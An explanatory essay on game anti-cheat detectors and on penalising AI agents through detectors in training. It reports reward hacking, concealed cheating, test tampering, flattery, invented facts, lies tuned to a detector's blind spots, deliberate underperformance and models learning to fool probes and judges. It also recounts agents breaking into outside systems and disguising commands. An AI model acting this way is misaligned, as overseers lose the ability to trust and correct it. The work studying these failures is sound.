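Cheaters are hard to count, but cheat prices are public, so Collins and colleagues used them to measure how well client-side detectors work. They found 80 websites selling cheats in late 2023, with subscriptions from $10 to $240 a month. The sites took ordinary credit cards, published customer reviews and often had a page showing which products currently worked.

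The researchers estimated that these sites had between 30,000 and 174,000 buyers a month and earned $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. They multiplied each site's traffic by the share of visitors who typically buy something from an online shop, from 0.7% to 4%. The estimate may be too low, because court records show that one site sold 5,848 cheats for Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the researchers' method gave at most 3,699.

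They then ran 14 experiments on the client-side defences of 11 popular shooters. Each experiment imitated something a cheat might do, such as altering a file or inserting code, and the researchers noted whether the game blocked it or punished the account. They ranked the games by the results. They also checked the status of cheats on nine sites for 37 days. The table shows six of the games.

| Game | Where the client-side detector runs | Rank for strength | Average share of time that cheats worked |
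|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 1 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 70% |
| Overwatch 2 | Ordinary program | 6 | 74% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 72% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | Ordinary program | joint 9 | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | Only basic protection | 11 | 98% |

Cheats for games with stronger defences cost more (a correlation of 0.948) and worked a smaller share of the time (a correlation of −0.765). A game's popularity had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats, so the difference in price is unlikely to come simply from the number of potential customers.

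Eleven games are a small sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.3 to −0.9, so the link with downtime could be modest. The downtime figures also come from the sellers, who have a reason to say their products work. A correlation can't show that the defences caused the higher prices, since players of some games may be willing to pay more.

Individual updates provide more direct evidence. After one update to the shooter The Finals, half of the cheats the researchers were monitoring stopped working within a day. Another update a few days later took five offline, and the sellers restored them in two to seven days. This suggests that updates do interrupt cheating, but only briefly. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat was available throughout the monitoring period, so a customer who picked the right product might have had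 no interruption.

The study did not test server-side detection, so Counter-Strike 2's low rank is not evidence about VACnet's performance. It also left out cheats that need special hardware. If strong client-side defences push customers towards that hardware, the price and downtime of software-only cheats will make those defences look more effective than they are.

Legal action has not ended the sale of cheats either. Selling cheats is legal in most countries, though South Korea and China have laws against cheat software. Game companies have won some copyright cases, and one seller closed after a US court ordered it to pay Blizzard $8 million. Bungie, the developer of Destiny 2, sued several other sellers. Most stopped selling cheats for that game, but all stayed in business.

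### Is cheating falling or only becoming dearer?

There is fairly good evidence that strong defences make cheating more expensive and less reliable, but much less evidence that they make it rarer. McDonald said in 2018 that Counter-Strike players were meeting fewer cheaters and complaining less, but gave no figures for how many players cheated. Complaints could also have fallen because cheaters switched to less obvious settings, which McDonald acknowledged were harder to detect.

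Recent company figures are mostly counts of penalties. GamesRadar's *As Battlefield 6 cheats already infest the open beta* reports that the game's anti-cheat system blocked more than 330,000 players during its 2025 public test, though some paid cheats reportedly still got through. Kicevski's *Arena Breakout* (2026) reports that another shooter, Arena Breakout: Infinite, penalised more than 45,000 instances of cheating in one season and banned over 8,000 accounts for ten years. Like Chess.com's closures, these counts can rise because more people cheat or because companies catch more cheaters.

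Higher prices probably put off some buyers, particularly if they would also lose a valuable account when banned. But Collins and colleagues didn't track the number of buyers as defences changed, so their data can't show how many gave up. Some customers may also have moved to a less protected game, which would help one company without reducing cheating overall.

A company could settle the question by having experts review a random sample of players every month, whether or not a detector had flagged them. In the XGuardian study, most reviews took less than five minutes, so reviewing 1,000 players would take about 80 hours. The experts would miss some careful cheaters, but if they applied the same standard each month, a fall in the share of players they judged to be cheating would be better evidence that cheating had declined than the number of bans.

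## What theory predicts when a detector becomes part of an agent's reward

A game company can make cheating more expensive only indirectly, by breaking cheats faster than their makers can repair them, but an AI developer can directly choose how much reward an agent loses when the detector flags an attempted violation. A short calculation shows how large that penalty must be to deter violations.

### The incentive condition

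Suppose a violation adds g to an agent's expected reward. The detector flags a violation with probability d and an honest attempt with probability f, and each flag costs P. An agent that breaks the rule gains g and loses dP on average, while an honest agent loses fP. The violation therefore pays whenever

g > (d − f)P.

In Keren's simulation, one well-timed engine move raised White's average score by 0.19 of a win, which gives a value for g. If the detector flags 5% of games with such a move and 1% of honest games, the penalty for a flag must exceed 0.19/0.04 = 4.75 wins to deter cheating. At that level, an honest agent loses on average 0.0475 of a win per game to false flags, a quarter of the gain from the engine move.

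Economists use the same inequality for courts. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, note that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence exactly as much as acquitting the guilty if people care only about average outcomes. In the chess example, cutting f from 1% to zero lowers the required penalty to 3.8 wins, and so does raising d from 5% to 6%. In Rizzolli and Stanca's laboratory experiments, where people chose whether to steal from one another, wrongful punishment weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittal did. Risk aversion can explain this difference, but an agent trained on average reward is not risk-averse.

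The required penalty depends on the difference between d and f, and the resulting loss to honest play depends on their ratio. The table uses the gain of 0.19 for the chess example and for four settings of HAWK, the Counter-Strike detector.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Penalty needed, in wins | Cost per honest game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess example | 5% | 1% | 4.75 | 0.05 |
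| HAWK, strictest | 35% | 3.4% | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| HAWK, balanced | 62% | 15% | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| HAWK, main | 73% | 28% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| HAWK, most sensitive | 89% | 64% | 0.76 | 0.49 |

None of HAWK's four settings is accurate enough to justify a ban by itself, but at each one, a penalty smaller than the reward for one win would deter this violation. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to deter a violation without being accurate enough to prove it. Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, points out that every system for judging cases must decide how strong the evidence has to be. A tribunal would reject all four settings, while a developer would probably choose the strictest because it penalizes honest play least.

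If the only penalty for a flag is forfeiting the game, the agent loses just its score from that game. Cheating lowers its expected score when 0.705 × (1 − d) is less than 0.515 × (1 − f), where 0.705 and 0.515 are the expected scores with and without cheating, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. If f is 1%, d must exceed about 28%. This threshold rises to 38% for two well-timed moves and 44% for four.

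In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use graded forfeiture. They multiply the reward by a power of the detector's estimated probability that a response is genuine, so a suspicious response gets little reward, but never a negative one. They first train the detector against a model that tries to evade it, then freeze it. They argue that ordinary training puts less pressure on the detector than that model did. However, a frozen detector cannot adapt if the agent finds a new weakness.

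Screening, which drops flagged attempts from training, can be even weaker than forfeiture. If the developer trains the agent to imitate its remaining wins, dropping a win has the same effect as forfeiting it. But if the developer rewards attempts for scoring above average, a dropped attempt has no effect on training, and the 95% of violations that escape the detector still score above average, so screening slows the reinforcement of cheating without reversing it.

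A penalty that deters one violation may fail to deter two. Using an engine for two moves in a game gains a player 0.307 of a win. If the detector flags 6% of such games, the penalty must exceed 6.1 wins to deter this, compared with 4.75 for one engine move.

### Severe penalties and frequent ones

This way of thinking comes from the economist Gary Becker. In his essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968), he assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. On this account, offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but face different costs and benefits.

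Becker's approach suggests that it is economical to catch few offenders and punish them severely, because police are expensive and a larger fine costs the state little. Under the incentive condition, a detector that flags 5% of violations with a penalty of 4.75 wins deters as well as one that flags 50% with a penalty of 0.39. But Becker also notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment.

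One reason to expect the same of agents is that violations can go unflagged by chance. An agent that tries a violation in ten games has a 60% probability of never being flagged, so training may reinforce the violation before the first penalty.

The other reason is that a common method of training language models limits the effect of a penalty. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method converts each reward into the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the group's average (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*). In a group of 16, no attempt can be more than √15, or about 3.9, standard deviations below the average, so increasing an already large penalty has little further effect.

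Suppose one of 16 chess games includes the engine move. The detector flags none of the games in about 82% of such groups. In those groups the move is worth about 0.36 standard deviations, which contributes 0.29 when averaged over all groups. The detector flags the move 5% of the time, and a flagged game can score at most 3.9 standard deviations below the group's average, so these flags subtract at most 0.05 × 3.9 = 0.19. Training would therefore reinforce the violation however large the penalty. A developer can avoid this limit by not dividing rewards by the standard deviation, or by subtracting the penalty after dividing.

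### Inspection games

In Becker's model, an offender faces a fixed chance of getting caught. In an inspection game, the inspector also chooses how often to check. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace these games to arms-control problems of the 1960s and treat them as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies such a game to one model that solves tasks and another that audits it. In the paper, "incentive" means only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so neither model has to reason about rewards.

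Suppose a violation gains the solver 0.19 wins, a caught violation loses it 2 wins, and audits make no mistakes. The solver does equally well by cheating or playing honestly if the auditor checks 0.19/2 = 9.5% of games. If the auditor gains 10 points per catch and loses 1 point per audit, it breaks even when 10% of games contain a violation. In equilibrium, the auditor therefore checks 9.5% of games and the solver cheats in 10%. If the solver cheated less often, auditing would lose points and the auditor would stop, so the solver would gain by cheating again.

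Doubling the penalty on the solver halves the audit rate but leaves violations at 10%, because the violation rate depends only on the auditor's rewards. Agarwal and colleagues also show that the equilibrium is not generally stable, so training may circle around it without settling. They address this by continually changing both models' rewards during training.

A simpler option for developers who control the audit rate is to commit to checking 10% of games whatever the auditor finds. This makes the expected loss from cheating 0.20, so cheating is no longer profitable. The difficulty returns if the auditor is a model trained on its own catches, or if staff lose interest as violations become rare.

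### When honest work earns nothing

The gain of 0.19 is an average, but an agent can learn to limit its violations to situations where the gain is larger. If a violation turns a certain loss into a certain win, g is 1, and in the chess example the penalty must exceed 25 wins.

The evolutionary biologist Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, examines this problem with a model of tasks that the agent may or may not be able to solve. A success earns 1. Honest effort costs 0.05, cheating costs 0.01 and concealing it costs another 0.02. The detector catches 90% of overt cheating and 10% of concealed cheating, and a flag forfeits the reward. These numbers are illustrative, and they give the following average payoffs:

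| Action | Solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work, or giving up if the task is impossible | 0.95 | 0 |
| Overt cheating | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Concealed cheating | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The penalty restores honesty on tasks the agent knows it can solve. On impossible tasks, it replaces overt cheating with concealed cheating. An uncertain agent cheats covertly if it thinks the chance that a task is impossible is above about 8%, because honest work then earns less than 0.87 on average.

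An incident in July 2026 fits this prediction about where cheating occurs. OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly to look for answers. Hochberg reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a shared message board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The incident isn't evidence that penalties lead to concealment, because it doesn't establish that training against a detector caused the behaviour.

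A fine on top of forfeiture can make concealed cheating unprofitable, but in this example the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward for success. If the detector also flags 5% of honest attempts, that threshold rises to 17.4 times the reward. If it flags honest attempts as often as concealed cheating, no fine is large enough.

A larger penalty also makes evasion more valuable. An agent that lowers its chance of a flag by x saves xP per attempt. In the chess example, an agent that learns to cheat in a way the detector flags only 2% of the time saves 0.14 of a win per game at the original penalty. The developer would then need a penalty of more than 19 wins, which would make further evasion even more valuable.

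Hochberg finds that removing the reward for cheating avoids this problem. In the chess test where agents reached a second engine through an open connection, the developer could close the connection. An agent that concealed its cheating would then lose 0.03 and gain nothing, whether or not anyone detected the cheating. This is the best remedy when available, but developers can fix only the flaws they know about.

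### What false positives teach an agent

If a detector flags honest attempts at random, the false flags lower the average reward of every honest strategy by the same amount. They make training noisier but don't change which honest strategy is best. Rad and colleagues study a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Whether the agent improves or gets worse depends only on the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. If it is negative, the agent gets steadily worse.

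*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that such errors scale the learning signal by d − f, so a detector with d at 5% and f at 1% gives 4% of the signal of a perfect one. In the study by Rad and colleagues, the checker's verdict is the whole reward, so a wrong answer has no other advantage. But when a violation also wins games, a positive difference isn't enough to stop it, and d − f has to exceed g/P.

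Random false flags can also make an agent avoid useful work. Rizzolli and Stanca cite a similar finding by Kaplow and Shavell, that judicial errors discourage people from socially desirable activities. If an agent can decline a task without penalty, it does better to decline when its chance of winning honestly is below fP, which is 4.75% in the chess example. The tasks it declines may be the difficult ones on which the developer most wants it to improve.

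False flags do more harm when they fall on exceptional play. Suppose the detector flags the best fifth of honest games 5% of the time and never flags the rest. The false-positive rate is still 1%, but with a penalty of 4.75 wins per flag, the best play loses an average of about 0.24 of a win per game. Training will discourage that play unless its advantage over weaker play is larger than that loss. If it isn't, the agent learns to play worse on purpose, as if FormaL had started missing shots deliberately after being banned for playing too well.

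Missed violations can also follow a pattern, so an average error rate that looks harmless can hide a reliable way to cheat. A detection rate of 5% could mean that the detector catches half of the violations in a tenth of positions and none elsewhere. An agent that learned which positions were which could cheat in the other nine tenths without being caught. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that the errors of software tests used as rewards were similarly concentrated on predictable tasks.

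### Where the comparison with human players holds

Human cheats and trained agents both move towards behaviour that brings rewards and escapes detection. Cheat makers sell the versions that detectors miss, and training reinforces the attempts that receive the most reward. Hochberg notes that training is also more efficient than natural selection, because it changes behaviour in the direction of higher reward instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance.

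The largest difference between a human cheater and an agent in training is the amount of feedback they get from the detector. A player may get one verdict, perhaps in a delayed ban wave, and then lose the account, while an agent gets a verdict on every attempt and keeps playing. If one style of cheating is flagged in 5% of games and another in 4%, it takes about 3,400 games of each to tell them apart at a z-score of 2. Few people could run that experiment with their own accounts, but a training run can supply the games. If the penalty depends on the detector's exact score, the agent can learn faster, because even an unflagged attempt reveals how suspicious it looked.

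The secrecy that protects Chess.com and Valve gives less protection when the detector is part of an agent's reward, because every penalty passes on some information about the detector. Delaying the verdicts would not help much either, because the developer still has to match each verdict to the right attempt, and the training update then contains the same information.

Chess detectors compare players with human players in general or with their own past games. Neither comparison suits an agent that is stronger than any human and keeps improving during training.

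Developers can make up for this by returning an agent to the same position a hundred times with every outside connection closed, and a hundred times with the connections open, and counting how often it finds the suspicious move. If it finds the move in 2 closed runs and 60 open ones, an outside connection is almost certainly responsible. An arbiter can't do this with a grandmaster, who would remember the position. The comparison is less reliable if the agent notices that the connections are closed and changes its play.

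Command logs can settle a case without such comparisons, but only if the agent can't alter the logs. During the July incident, according to Hochberg, agents wrongly expected the test's scorer to read their transcripts and disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own graders and monitors read.

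Wrong flags reduce an agent's skill and distort its behaviour. Developers can overlook this harm more easily than the damage a wrong flag does to a human player's career, because nobody appeals.

### Appeals, calibrated forecasts and random checks

The AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed in August 2026 that agents should be able to appeal when they believe a task is impossible or its test is faulty. The agent could stop and submit evidence, such as proof that a necessary file was missing. A separate checker would judge the appeal and pass difficult cases to stronger checkers and eventually to a human. This would give agents an alternative to cheating on impossible tasks and let the developer learn about broken tasks.

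Millidge would discourage false appeals by making the agent state its chance of success and scoring the forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If an appeal has a 30% chance, stating 30% gives an average error of 0.21 and stating 90% gives 0.57, so honest forecasts do best. But the score doesn't discourage hopeless appeals, because an agent that states 0% and loses has a perfect forecast. Appeals would need a separate penalty, and a large one would also deter justified appeals.

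In Hochberg's model, the reward for reporting an impossible task is hard to set. It has to exceed 0.87, the payoff from concealed cheating, or the agent will keep cheating. Suppose a report earns 1 unless a check finds that the task was solvable. If the developer checks 20% of reports, the agent still conceals its cheating on tasks it considers 8% to 35% likely to be impossible, because a report might turn out to be false. Checking 14% removes this range, but checking less than 14% leads the agent to report tasks it could have solved. The developer can't calculate what share to check without knowing how much cheating the detector misses.

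The order in which the reward and penalty are introduced may also matter. Hochberg trained small simulated networks in which learning on solvable tasks affected behaviour on impossible ones. When the reward for reports arrived together with the penalty, 50 of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating, because concealment became established before the agent had tried reporting often enough to learn its value. When the reward came first, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reporting.

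Millidge also proposes having the agent write a confession after each attempt and predict whether the ordinary checker found the same violation. A confession to a violation that the agent expects the checker to have missed would be especially informative. The developer must reward confessions separately, or the agent could learn to commit violations that are easy to confess. Even with separate rewards, Millidge acknowledges that training the same network to predict which violations the checker misses could make it better at evading the checker.

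Attempts that look clean to both the checker and the agent would still face a small chance of a thorough random audit, which can catch violations the ordinary detector never flags. If an audit finds 90% of violations and the penalty equals 10 wins, auditing 2.1% of games is enough to deter a violation that gains 0.19 wins. Deterring a gain of 1 win requires auditing 11%. But if audit verdicts affect the agent's reward, the agent can learn to evade audits too.

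Developers could instead judge evidence accumulated over many attempts, as the e-value tests do. With a detection rate d of 5% and a false-positive rate f of 1%, a single flag is weak evidence of cheating. But if an agent cheats in a tenth of 10,000 games, the detector should flag about 140 games, compared with 100 if the agent always played honestly, which gives a z-score of about 4. This test requires a precise estimate of f, since honest play with a false-positive rate of 1.4% would produce the same count.

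This evidence is difficult to turn into a penalty because it doesn't identify which games to punish. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every attempt in a group changes nothing when training compares the attempts with one another. The agent also changes during training, so early games are evidence about a different version of it. Accumulated evidence is more useful for deciding when to stop training and look for the flaw. Similarly, according to Hochberg, OpenAI leaves the rewards of samples flagged by its misalignment monitors unchanged because penalising them could teach the model to hide misbehaviour.

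### Predictions for training experiments

The incentive condition predicts a threshold for the penalty. If an experimenter fixes the gain from a violation (g) at 0.19 of a win, the detection rate (d) at 5% and the false-positive rate (f) at 1%, violations should increase when the penalty is well below 4.75 wins and decrease when it is well above. A detector with rates of 24% and 20% should have the same threshold because the difference between its rates is the same, but at that penalty false positives would take an average of 0.95 of a win per game from honest play. If training instead standardises rewards within groups of 16, even a penalty of 100 wins should fail to deter violations at rates of 5% and 1%.

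A fixed detector should become less accurate when its verdicts affect the reward, and agents should gain more from evading it as the penalty rises. A control run could record the detector's verdicts but leave them out of the reward. If the detection rate falls equally in both runs, the penalty did not cause the fall. Agents penalised according to the detector's exact score should learn to evade it faster than agents penalised only for crossing a threshold.

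The remaining violations should occur mostly on tasks that the agent doubts it can complete honestly. Experimenters could test this by mixing tasks known to be impossible with solvable ones and adding a second detector that is not used in training. In Hochberg's example, 30% of tasks are impossible and the second detector catches 60% of concealed cheating. The share of attempts flagged by the training detector falls from 29% to 3%, while the second detector still flags 18%. An audit of about 48 attempts would usually reveal this gap, but if only 0.3% of attempts contained concealed cheating, the audit would need about 4,800. Agreement between the detectors would not prove honesty, because the agent might have learned to evade both.

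A cleaner test would train two groups of agents against detectors with the same average false-positive rate. One detector's false flags would fall on honest play at random, and the other's would fall only on the strongest honest play. If the theory is right, the second group should play worse than the first once the detectors are switched off.

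## Experiments that train AI models against a detector

In some experiments that put a detector into a model's reward, a penalty almost eliminated cheating, but in others the model kept cheating in ways the detector missed. Nearly all of these experiments trained language models to write code or answer questions. The incentive condition explains some of the differences between them.

In an early experiment, according to Hochberg, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training the model still cheated but no longer revealed that it meant to. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, explain that the second model looked for plans to cheat in the written reasoning. A model can cheat without writing down a plan,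 so the penalty could change what it wrote without changing what it did. Hochberg adds that Baker and colleagues saw a case for not training hard against what a model writes in its reasoning, even if the model then performs less well. They called this loss of performance a "monitorability tax".

### Three tasks with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied in more detail what makes such a penalty work or fail. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on three tasks with known loopholes. The model wrote no reasoning, so the detectors could check only its answers.

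The first task was to solve programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, so a model could replace the real tests by writing its own function with that name. This is tampering, as when models edited the stored position in Palisade's chess experiment.

In the second task, the model answered patients' medical questions. Each question ended with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1 point, but a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5, so the model could gain by flattering patients. The third task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward combined the amount of detail, the share of claims that were true and the quality of the writing, with double weight on detail. Without a detector, the model learned to invent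 facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of true claims fell from 23% to 11%. Flattering patients and inventing facts don't break an explicit rule, so the programming task is the closest of the three to cheating at a game.

Hacking can start early or late in training, or not at all, so the researchers trained ten models in every setting, each with the training data in a different order. They counted a programming run as hacking if hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's rate of correct answers fell below half its original level. Without a detector, all ten models learned to hack.

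### Probes and language-model judges

Wong and colleagues tested two types of detector. One was a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing or writing text. Developers rarely have examples of a hack before it first happens, so the researchers trained the probe for programming tasks on unrelated examples of deception, flattery and deliberate underperformance. The probe scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers flagged those above a threshold.

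A language-model judge is a second model that reads the task and the response and rates how much the response looks like reward hacking. Here the judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model than the one in training. Its instructions described reward hacking in general and how the task was graded, but did not mention the loophole.

On recorded answers to programming problems, the judge flagged 67% of hacks and 3.5% of other answers, while the probe flagged 51% of hacks and about 10% of other answers. The researchers then added each detector to the reward, subtracting 3 points for every flagged attempt, the same number of points a correct solution earned.

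In most runs, the models hacked anyway. Models trained with the judge ended up only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. Models trained on a version of the task without the loophole did far better.

### When the penalty makes honesty pay

For comparison, Wong and colleagues made artificial detectors by taking the correct label for each response and flipping some of the labels at random. An artificial detector with 90% accuracy flags 90% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty, so with this detector it earns on average

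3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

When hacking broke out, the models were solving about 35% of the problems honestly. An honest attempt therefore earns on average

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

so a model does better by trying to solve the problem.

With a penalty of 3 points, a model scores higher on average by being honest than by cheating if the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is greater than the share of problems it can't solve. The table applies this rule to the error rates measured before training.

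| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of problems a model must solve for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Artificial, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 36% |
| Probe trained on unrelated examples | 51% | 10% | 59% |
| Probe trained on this loophole | 92% | about 5% | 13% |

At a solve rate of 35%, hacking had a higher expected reward than not hacking under the ordinary probe, even if the model never learned to evade the probe. Under the judge, the two had about the same expected reward, so a small loss in the judge's accuracy was enough to make hacking worthwhile. The simple penalties therefore failed partly because they were too small for the detectors' error rates.

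The last row describes a probe trained on hacks recorded in three earlier runs. The probe suppressed hacking, as expected from the table. A developer could build such a probe only after letting the model hack at least once.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

The artificial detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the artificial detectors making errors at random. If a detector misses hacks at random, every hack is equally likely to be caught, however the model writes it. But a real detector tends to miss particular kinds of hack, and training reinforces them.

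The comparison at 90% accuracy is weaker evidence than the one at 70%, because the 90% artificial detector also caught many more hacks than the judge did (90% compared with 67%). According to the table, the 70% detector should have deterred hacking less than the judge, but it deterred hacking at least as well. The judge must therefore have become less effective during training.

In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that were not used in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same runs. A second judge added to catch evasion may therefore miss much of what the first one misses. The researchers caution that stronger judges, or judges with better instructions, might not have the same weaknesses.

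The judges' accuracy before training was a poor guide to which would work best. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B both caught 67% of the recorded hacks, and their overall accuracy was within one percentage point. Yet models trained with a penalty from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained with a penalty from Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy, but the researchers compared only four judges. Qwen3 235B performed better when it could reason before giving its rating, but GLM 5.1 performed worse.

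A model can evade a probe by writing hacks of a kind the probe already tended to miss, or its activations can change so that the same text gets a lower score. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues gave each response to both the trained model and the original model and compared the probe's scores. The scores averaged 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. This change came late, after the model was already hacking regularly by exploiting the probe's existing errors. It was concentrated in the layer that the probe used and one nearby.

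A low probe score from a trained model is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Hochberg reached a similar conclusion from published data on 266 training runs. Rescoring the outputs with an unchanged model's activations revealed some problems that the trained models' low scores had hidden, but other failures showed up only in checks of behaviour.

The clearest sign that models exploit patterns in a detector's errors comes from lie detection. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. They used a lie detector to help label the answers for training. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. If d is the detection rate, an average lie is worth

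2 × (1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d.

If the detector had missed lies at random, lying would have scored better on average than honesty, which earned 1 point, only at detection rates below a third. With one training method, however, models lied in over 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below roughly 70–75%. At a detection rate of 70%, an average lie is worth −0.1 points, so lying scored better only because the models had learned which lies the detector would miss. The calculation is approximate because the reward came from a separate model trained to predict the labels.

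The detector in that study used the original model's activations, so changes inside the trained model could not fool it, but the wording of the trained model's answers still did.

### Detectors with nothing to exploit

At the other extreme, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a detector can identify cheating without error. The model must combine a set of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer into one file, and a second file contains the test. It can cheat by altering the numbers, the target or the test, but a program detects every such change by comparing the files with the originals, so the model can avoid detection only by not tampering. This is like replaying a chess game to find an illegal change to the board.

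The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. This small share was enough for cheating to peak at 80–90% of attempts during later reinforcement learning. They then repeated the training with a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for tampering, where an honest solution earned 1 point. All three penalties pushed cheating below 20%, and larger ones worked faster. Honest performance recovered and kept improving.

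Even with the penalties, a model that tampered received between 0.25 and 0.75 points, while one that failed honestly received none. Cheating therefore raised the model's score on any problem it couldn't solve, which may be why the penalties reduced cheating without eliminating it.

The penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tests, which did not involve the file comparison. On one of them, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% with the largest penalty. Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any penalty.

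*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several imperfect detectors on one programming task, where the model could pass the visible tests by copying the expected outputs into its code. One detector used only the words in the answer. At first, it gave a random cheating answer a higher score than a random honest one 96% of the time. After the model had trained for 240 rounds with a penalty based on that score, the figure was 14%, so the detector usually rated cheating answers as more honest than honest ones. By then, cheating had returned to 46% of the passing answers.

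A probe not used in that run still flagged 96% of the cheating answers. The model had changed the wording that the detector relied on but kept cheating in the same way. When the researchers based the penalty on a probe instead, with the same weight, cheating stayed rare. The type of detector can therefore determine how often a model cheats, even when the task and the size of the penalty are the same.

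### How large the penalty should be

The penalties in that study equalled the detector's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a fixed weight. Passing the visible tests earned 1 point. Jiang and colleagues varied the weight and measured how many of the passing answers cheated:

| Weight of the penalty | Passing answers that cheated, with a probe |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
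| 2 | 2–3% |
| 10 | 1–5% |

The threshold roughly matches the incentive condition. With a strong penalty, honest answers passed the tests in about 30% of attempts. At a weight of 0.5, a cheater keeps at least 0.5 points even if the probe gives its maximum score, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average. At a weight of 1, cheating earns less than honesty only if the probe's score is high enough. At a weight of 2, a high probe score makes the reward for cheating negative.

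The strong penalties also raised the share of honest passing answers from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, because models that could no longer gain by cheating learned to solve more problems.

Wong and colleagues also found that weak penalties fail. A penalty of 1.5 points, half the original, did not reduce hacking. At a solve rate of 35%, a successful hack gains 1.95 points over an honest attempt, so a 1.5-point penalty would have been too small even if the detector had caught every hack.

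But in their experiments, strong penalties had a drawback that did not appear in HackTrace. When the average penalty early in training was larger relative to the rest of the reward, hacking was less common (a correlation of −0.65), but the models' activations also changed more in ways that lowered the probe's score (a weaker correlation, with a magnitude of 0.24). In the most extreme setting, every response lost up to 6 points in proportion to its probe score. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and produced useless answers that the probe did not flag.

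False positives probably explain much of this difference. The ordinary probe flagged about 10% of honest programming answers, and a penalty proportional to its score lowered the reward for almost all of them. In HackTrace, the probes separated honest from cheating answers much better, so honest answers lost little reward even at a penalty weight of 10. A strong penalty can work well with a very accurate detector but ruin training with a poor one.

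### Easier problems

Making the task easier reduces hacking without changing the detector. Wong and colleagues replaced some of the hard programming problems with easier ones, which raised the model's starting performance from 20% to 49%. Without any detector, the share of runs in which the model hacked fell from 100% to 60%. Hacking also began about 70 rounds later on average. Training with detectors showed the same trend.

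A model that solves more problems honestly gains less by cheating. At a solve rate of 35%, a hack is worth 1.95 points more than an honest attempt, and at 50% it is worth 1.5 points more. On easier problems, training also reinforces more honest successes before the model discovers the loophole. The researchers doubled the length of the runs on the easy problems to test whether hacking was only delayed, and the results hardly changed.

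This fits the prediction that agents cheat mainly where honest work brings little reward, but it limits the remedy. Developers often want to train a model on problems it can't yet solve, and hacking increases reward most on those problems.

### Screening compared with penalties

Screening, which drops flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them, avoids one problem with penalties. When Wong and colleagues screened with a probe, the models' activations did not change to evade it. However, some models still hacked in ways the probe had missed from the start, and screening with judges instead of a probe had no benefit.

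Screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. The researchers had defined a hack as an answer that replaced the tests and did not solve the problem. Some answers replaced the tests but also contained a correct solution, so they passed screening and received full reward. This reinforced the habit of replacing the tests, and nothing counteracted it because screening removed hacks without penalizing the model for them.

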